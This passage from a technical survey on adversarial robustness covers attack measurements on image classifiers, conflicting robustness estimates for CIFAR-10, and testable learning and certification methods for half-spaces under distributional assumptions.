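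The measured values of λ are rough. An image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values, and the box has zero volume unless there are more images than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reached about 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals, and each seed class has only 300 originals. With nearly as many directions as images, the lengths of the narrowest sides are underestimated. For Gaussian data, this effect would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 × 96 and only 0.03 at 32 × 32, even with 30,000 independent images, so some of the measured rise is probably an artefact. The conclusion about the theorem is more reliable, because its bound would still be empty if λ were a hundred times smaller.

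A small volume is no guarantee of robustness, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also ran attacks on trained networks. They used 16 networks per dataset and resolution, combining four architectures with ordinary training, adversarial training and two ways of cleaning the input. They then measured how large a change was needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network in each case, the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in steps of 1/255, was:

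| Task | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Which generator made the image | 2.2 | 0.45 |

Attacks were much harder to see in the larger images, but whether they were smaller depends on the measure, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. The ℓ2 length of the change needed for vegetable seeds grew from about 2.9 to 4.6. Simply enlarging the small images would have increased it to about 18.

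The study also covers targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. It proves that on the cube, the extra change needed to reach a chosen label becomes negligible as the dimension grows, if each class has bounded density and each label keeps a fixed share of the cube. In the experiments, the mean squared change for a targeted attack fell from 3.8 to 2.25 times that of an untargeted one on vegetable seeds, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 times for the generators. The theorem can't explain either result, because it assumes bounded density, which the study found to be unrealistic.

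Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that, because of localisation, the inevitability theorems imply nothing about these images, even though attacks get easier as resolution increases. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause this trend. Another possible cause is a shortage of training examples. The number of training images stayed the same while the dimension grew 39-fold, and in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning needs more examples as the dimension rises.

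### Conflicting estimates for CIFAR-10

The estimates for CIFAR-10 now range from almost perfect robustness to a ceiling of two thirds:

| Source of the estimate | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between sample images | 8/255 | 100% |
| Half-space error region, about 5% ordinary error | 8/255 | 93.7% |
| Ambiguous error region, at least 8% ordinary error | 8/255 | 82% |
| Best network in Zhang and Evans's comparison, under attack | 8/255 | 66% |
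| Bayes-error formula | 2/255 | 67.49% |

The optimistic and pessimistic figures disagree more than the budgets make it appear. At a budget of 2/255, the half-space estimate is 94.7%, which is 27 percentage points away from the Bayes-error formula's figure.

The gap arises partly because the two calculations define an error differently. The half-space estimate assumes that every image has one true label and compares the prediction with the true label of the altered image, so a change in the true label within the perturbation set is not itself an error. The Bayes-error formula allows an image to have several possible labels and requires the prediction to stay the same throughout the perturbation set. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* also tests a stricter definition, under which the prediction must match every label possible within the set. On a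 synthetic problem with two overlapping classes, this stricter definition lowers a network's robust accuracy from 84% to practically zero.

The modelling assumptions probably matter more. The half-space estimate only requires counting fresh images on each side of a cut, while the Bayes-error formula requires the density of every class everywhere. The kernel estimate also creates overlap between images that are far apart in the sample. The paper estimates that the Bayes error of its two image datasets is only 3.1% to 5.2% without an attacker, but it uses a different method for these figures. The increase to a robust error of 32.5% for CIFAR-10 therefore combines the effects of the attack and the change in method. Running the kernel estimate with an attack budget of zero would separate them.

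The paper answers the evidence of separation by arguing that photographs lose information, so some labels must be uncertain, as disagreements between annotators show. But most of those disagreements are slight. Zhang and Evans found a label uncertainty below 0.1 for more than 80% of the test images. Even if some photographs are ambiguous, a clear photograph of a cat need not lie within 2/255 of a clear photograph of a dog.

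Trained networks give another reason to doubt the ceiling. The best one in Zhang and Evans's comparison classified about 92% of images correctly without an attack and 66% at 8/255. If no classifier can exceed 67.49% at 2/255, this network must lose at least 24 points between 0 and 2/255 and hardly any between 2/255 and 8/255. That would be strange. It is still possible, because the 66% was measured with attacks and the true robust accuracy may be lower.

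*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined randomized smoothing with adversarial training and certified 81% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 63% at 0.5, using a different network for each radius. These certified figures avoid the uncertainty of CLEVER, on which the 78.2% of Emmanouilidis and colleagues depends. A budget of 2/255 requires a radius of 0.43. At that radius, the best certified accuracy of these networks must lie between 63% and 81%, and linear interpolation gives about 68%.

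## Checking distributional assumptions from data

The Bayes-error ceiling for CIFAR-10 depends on estimated densities that nobody can compare with the true ones. Many positive results similarly depend on assumptions about the data. They guarantee low robust risk if the data are, for example, robustly realizable, log-Lipschitz or Gaussian, but we can trust the guarantee only as far as we have evidence that the assumption holds. Usually the only evidence is a sample, and many assumptions can't be verified from a sample of any size.

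### A list of points that passes for a Gaussian

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. A test of Gaussianity under this distance has to accept the standard Gaussian and reject every distribution more than, say, 0.1 away from it. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) point out in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* that no finite number of examples is enough for such a test.

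To see why, suppose we draw 10¹⁵ points from the Gaussian and keep the list. The uniform distribution on this list is at total variation distance 1 from the Gaussian, the largest possible, because it puts all its probability on the list and the Gaussian puts none there. But a million draws from the list contain a repeat with probability at most 0.05%, and without a repeat they look exactly like a million draws from the Gaussian. By the two-worlds argument, a test that usually accepts the Gaussian usually accepts the uniform distribution on the list too.

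Similar lists rule out any test of whether a distribution has a bounded density or is log-concave. Uniformity over strings of d bits can be tested, because there are only finitely many strings, but the test needs about 2^(d/2) examples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits.

Unknown smoothness causes the same problem for confidence intervals. Barber's intervals for label probabilities can be short if we know a limit on how fast the probability changes between inputs. Knowing only that some finite limit exists does not help, because a smooth function can match any pattern of 0s and 1s on a finite list of points if it is steep enough. Barber's lower bound on the length of the intervals therefore still holds if we widen each point into a tiny ball. Estimating the limit from the sample fails in the same way CLEVER did on the staircase.

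Some assumptions need no test. The Hoeffding audit can replace the assumption of robust realizability. For ordinary error, *Relatively Smart* (2026) calls the question of testing assumptions trivial in the realizable case, because the tester can look at labels.

### Testing only what the proof uses

An audit cannot confirm a guarantee that compares a classifier with the best one in a class. Agnostic learning requires such a guarantee. The labels need not follow any rule in the class, but the learner must come within ε of the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves. For half-spaces (linear classifiers), no known agnostic learner is efficient for every distribution. If the inputs are Gaussian, agnostic learning of half-spaces takes time polynomial in the input dimension d for fixed ε.

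Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learned classifier errs on 25% of fresh examples. The inputs may be Gaussian, in which case the guarantee holds and every half-space errs on at least 24% of them. Or the guarantee may have failed because the inputs are not Gaussian, and the learner missed a half-space that makes almost no errors. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan observe that the error rate is the same in both cases.

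Their solution, testable learning, pairs the learner with a tester that either accepts the data or declines. The pair must meet two requirements:

- Composability: for every distribution of labelled examples, if the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, the learner comes within ε of the best error in the class with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Completeness: if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

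Composability requires only that the learner succeed on the data the tester accepts, which need not be Gaussian. Completeness rules out a tester that always rejects. Repeating the test can move the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 as close to 0 and 1 as the user likes.

For half-spaces and the standard Gaussian, the tester compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates:

1. For each coordinate, check that values beyond a cut-off are rare, and decline if they are not.
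2. Draw a fresh sample and discard every example with a coordinate beyond the cut-off.
3. Average every product of at most Δ coordinates over the sample and compare the result with the Gaussian value. For example, x₁ and x₁x₂ should average 0, x₁² should average 1 and x₁⁴ should average 3. Decline if any average is too far off.
4. Otherwise accept.

Without the cut-off, the moments would have the problem that Bahadur and Savage described for the mean.

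The learner fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels −1 and +1 and thresholds it to get a classifier. This works if some such polynomial is close to the best half-space on most inputs. A polynomial can't jump from −1 to +1, so it is wrong in a thin slab along the boundary, and it takes very large values far from the boundary. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan limit both kinds of error by proving that when the moments match the Gaussian's, few inputs lie far out in any direction and no slab of width ε holds more than order ε of the inputs. The proof uses no other property of the Gaussian. A long enough list of Gaussian points passes the test, as it should, because half-spaces are just as easy to learn on the list.

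The bound on slabs also applies to robustness, because an ℓ2 attacker with budget r can change a half-space's answer only on inputs in a slab of width 2r around its boundary. If the data pass the test with ε = 2r, every half-space therefore has a margin area of at most order r.

Nobody could run this tester as written, because at ε = 0.1 the formula for Δ requires moments up to order 281,000. A follow-up to the paper reduced the computing time from about d^(1/ε⁴) to about d^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithms in the exponent, but this bound still describes only how the computing time grows.

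### When the list does matter

Inputs drawn from a fixed list of Gaussian points don't cause a problem for learning half-spaces, but they do for convex sets. If the inputs are Gaussian, an agnostic learner for convex sets needs time of about d^(√d) for fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that every tester-learner pair for this class needs time exponential in d.

The proof starts from a list of random Gaussian points. In high dimension, one can remove a small fraction of them so that no remaining point lies in the convex hull of the others. For any subset of the remaining points, some convex set then contains exactly that subset, so convex sets can label the points in any pattern. A learner that has seen only a small part of the list therefore can't predict the rest, and the tester has to decline. But the tester also has to accept a true Gaussian, and it can't tell the list from one.

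*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) develops this contrast into a general method. Total variation distance considers every possible event, whereas this method considers only events from a limited class, such as "the patient satisfies this small decision tree". It checks whether any of them is more likely under the data than under the reference distribution. A sample of order VC/ε² is enough, where VC is the VC dimension of that class. Convex sets have infinite VC dimension, so this bound does not cover them.

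Slabs have VC dimension of order d, so a sample of order d/ε² contains enough information to check all of them at once. The tester uses moments instead because searching through all slabs is slow. Most work on testable learning likewise aims to reduce computing time rather than the number of examples.

A tester can also accept more than one distribution. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) gives a tester and a learner for half-spaces through the origin, and the tester must accept every distribution in a family.

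### Testers that may abstain

Two papers from November 2026 apply the idea to property testing, where an algorithm checks whether a function has some property without learning the function. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) defines a distribution-robust tester, which can accept, reject or abstain. Under any input distribution, with high probability, it must not reject a function that has the property or accept one that differs from every such function on more than a fraction ε of inputs. If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, it must also not abstain. "Robust" here means robust to wrong assumptions about the distribution, not to perturbed inputs.

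The companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026), asks whether a function is a half-space. With the standard Gaussian as the assumed distribution and ε fixed, the costs grow with the input dimension d as follows:

| When the answer must be right | With queries | With random labelled examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the inputs are Gaussian | Constant | About √d |
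| Always, but the tester may abstain if the inputs are not Gaussian | At most order d^(2/3) | At least order d^(2/3) |
| Always, without abstaining | About d | About d |

For d = 3,072, the three rates √d, d^(2/3) and d are 55, 211 and 3,072. But the full bound for the new tester is of order d^(2/3)/ε³⁸, so at ε = 0.1 the d^(2/3) term is multiplied by 10³⁸. Chen and colleagues did not try to reduce this factor.

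Their tester measures the distance from an input to the supposed flat boundary in two ways. It projects the input onto an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It also queries noisy copies of the input and converts the share p that keep the input's label into a distance Φ⁻¹(p), the formula for the radius in randomized smoothing. For a half-space the two distances are equal everywhere, but if the function is far from every half-space, they differ on average under any distribution that passes a few simple checks. The tester also checks that almost no inputs lie unusually far out, since such inputs would make its estimates too noisy.

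The lower bound for random examples shows that a small change in the input distribution can invalidate the √d figure. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian but slightly stretched in one unknown direction, by a factor that does not depend on d. Detecting the stretch takes order d examples. With fewer than order d^(2/3), a noisy function that is far from every half-space can look, on stretched data, like a half-space on unstretched data, because the stretch hides the noise's effect on the statistic that the √d tester uses.

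Chen and colleagues also list sharper bounds from the AI model GPT-6 Astra as conjectures. One is that order log d queries are enough if the tester can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Another is that a tester restricted to random examples needs order d of them, which would leave it no real advantage over learning the half-space.

The number of queries needed to test other properties varies widely. For the conjunctions that Gourdeau and colleagues studied, a distribution-robust tester for uniform data needs a number of queries that does not depend on d, while a tester that is not allowed to abstain needs about d^(1/3). Monotone functions, which never switch from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1, are much harder to test. Testing them takes about √d queries if the inputs are certain to be uniform, but a tester that chooses all its queries in advance and must detect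 when the inputs are not uniform needs a number of queries exponential in d^(1/4).

A tester of this kind only establishes that a classifier agrees with some half-space on most natural inputs. That is not enough for a certifier who can only query the classifier and hopes that it is a half-space. The fragile grid classifiers would pass, because they agree on practically all natural inputs with a constant classifier, which counts as a half-space.

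### Robust half-spaces under log-concave data

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, give an agnostic learner that also limits the probability of the margin area. They assume that the input distribution is log-concave, has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The learner's ordinary error is then within order ε of the best half-space's, and its margin area has probability of order r + ε. It runs in time about d^(1/ε²), again ignoring logarithms in the exponent, which matches the running time of the best learners that ignore robustness.

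Fast learners output a thresholded polynomial, which can be fragile, instead of a half-space. For example, a classifier might multiply 100 coordinates and predict the sign of the product. On Gaussian data, 55% of inputs have at least one coordinate within 0.01 of zero, so an attacker who can move inputs by a distance of r = 0.01 can change the classifier's answer on all of them. The same attacker can change a half-space's answer on at most 0.8% of inputs.

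Lange and Vasilyan therefore fit the polynomial under the extra constraint that random noise of standard deviation 10r in each coordinate rarely changes the label. The resulting classifier can still be fragile at some inputs, so a repair step estimates the share of each input's noisy copies that have a different label, and reverses the input's label if that share is very high.

Suppose that at some input x at most 11% of the noisy copies have a different label. If an attacker moves x by at most r, the shares change by at most 5 percentage points, because r is small compared with the noise. At least 84% of the copies of the new point therefore still have x's label. If the new point has the same label as x, the repair step keeps that label. If it has the other label, the repair step reverses it, because at least 84% of its copies have a different label. The repaired classifier gives x's label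 in both cases.

The constraint keeps the average share of copies that change label low, and the share of inputs where more than 10% of copies change label is at most ten times that average. No single threshold is certain to give both low error and low sensitivity to noise, so the learner finds four thresholds that achieve both as a weighted mixture. It then cuts the space into four parts along a random direction and uses one threshold in each part, which removes protection only from inputs near the cuts.

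As with the moment tester, the theorem gives growth rates but no usable numbers. It requires ε to be at least d^(−1/7), which is 0.32 for d = 3,072. With the constants in the proof, the bound on the margin area includes a term of about 2,000r, so the bound is trivial unless r is below 0.0005.

The learner does not test log-concavity, and no sample could confirm it. But it might be possible to test the consequences of log-concavity that the proof uses. The moment test already covers thin slabs, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) sketches how to build testable learners from a method that certifies light tails.

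The finished classifier is easier to check than the data. Lange and Vasilyan describe a verifier that first confirms that the classifier has the form their learner produces. It then accepts an input only if few noisy copies of the input change label and no cut is within r. Whatever the data distribution, it never accepts an input whose label an attacker can change. Log-concavity is needed only to guarantee that the verifier accepts most inputs. The Hoeffding audit can therefore use this verifier like any other incomplete verifier, and only the comparison with the best half-space still depends on the assumption.

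The deterministic version of this verifier assumes that every efficient randomized algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Without that assumption, the user can assemble the classifier from the learner's parameters and random noise that the user generates, and accept a small chance that the verifier is unsound.

A brief search of arXiv found no published method that both tests its assumption about the data and certifies robust risk. For half-spaces, one could be built from existing results. Bun and colleagues give testable learners that output an actual half-space, provided they can query the labels of inputs they choose. If the data also pass the moment test, the margin area of that half-space is of order r, and its robust risk is at most the best ordinary error plus a term of order ε + r. For a single half-space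 that is already trained, though, applying the distance formula to fresh examples gives a more precise answer with far less work.

### Short proofs for single predictions

The certificates in *Proofs as Explanations* assume that the true rule belongs to a known class and that at most b training examples are corrupt, but they do not depend on the distribution.

If the true rule is a half-space through the origin and no examples are corrupt, negating the negative examples puts all the points on the positive side. Any sum of these points with non-negative weights is also on that side. If a new input x is such a sum, every half-space that fits the data labels it positive. By Carathéodory's theorem, d of the points are enough to form the sum in d dimensions, so proving the label of a 3,072-dimensional input takes at most 3,072 examples, however large the training set.

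Proofs can be long even for very simple classes. If exactly one of n inputs is positive, the VC dimension is 1, but proving that a particular input is the positive one takes all n − 1 negative examples. Allowing for b corrupt examples multiplies the worst-case length by at least b + 1. For half-spaces in 3,072 dimensions with b = 10, some proofs therefore need at least 33,792 examples.

The distribution still determines how much training data is needed before a given input has a proof, and inputs near the boundary of the true rule need the most. If no half-space fits the sample with at most b mistakes, the sample refutes the assumption about the class, but by the two-worlds argument no sample can confirm that assumption.

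In this paper, robustness means tolerance of corrupt training data, but for half-spaces the proofs can also cover altered inputs. The set of inputs that can be proved positive from the data is convex. Therefore, if all 2d corners of an ℓ1 diamond can be proved positive, the true label is positive throughout the diamond, and any half-space that makes at most b mistakes on the training data is robust there in the exact-in-the-ball sense.
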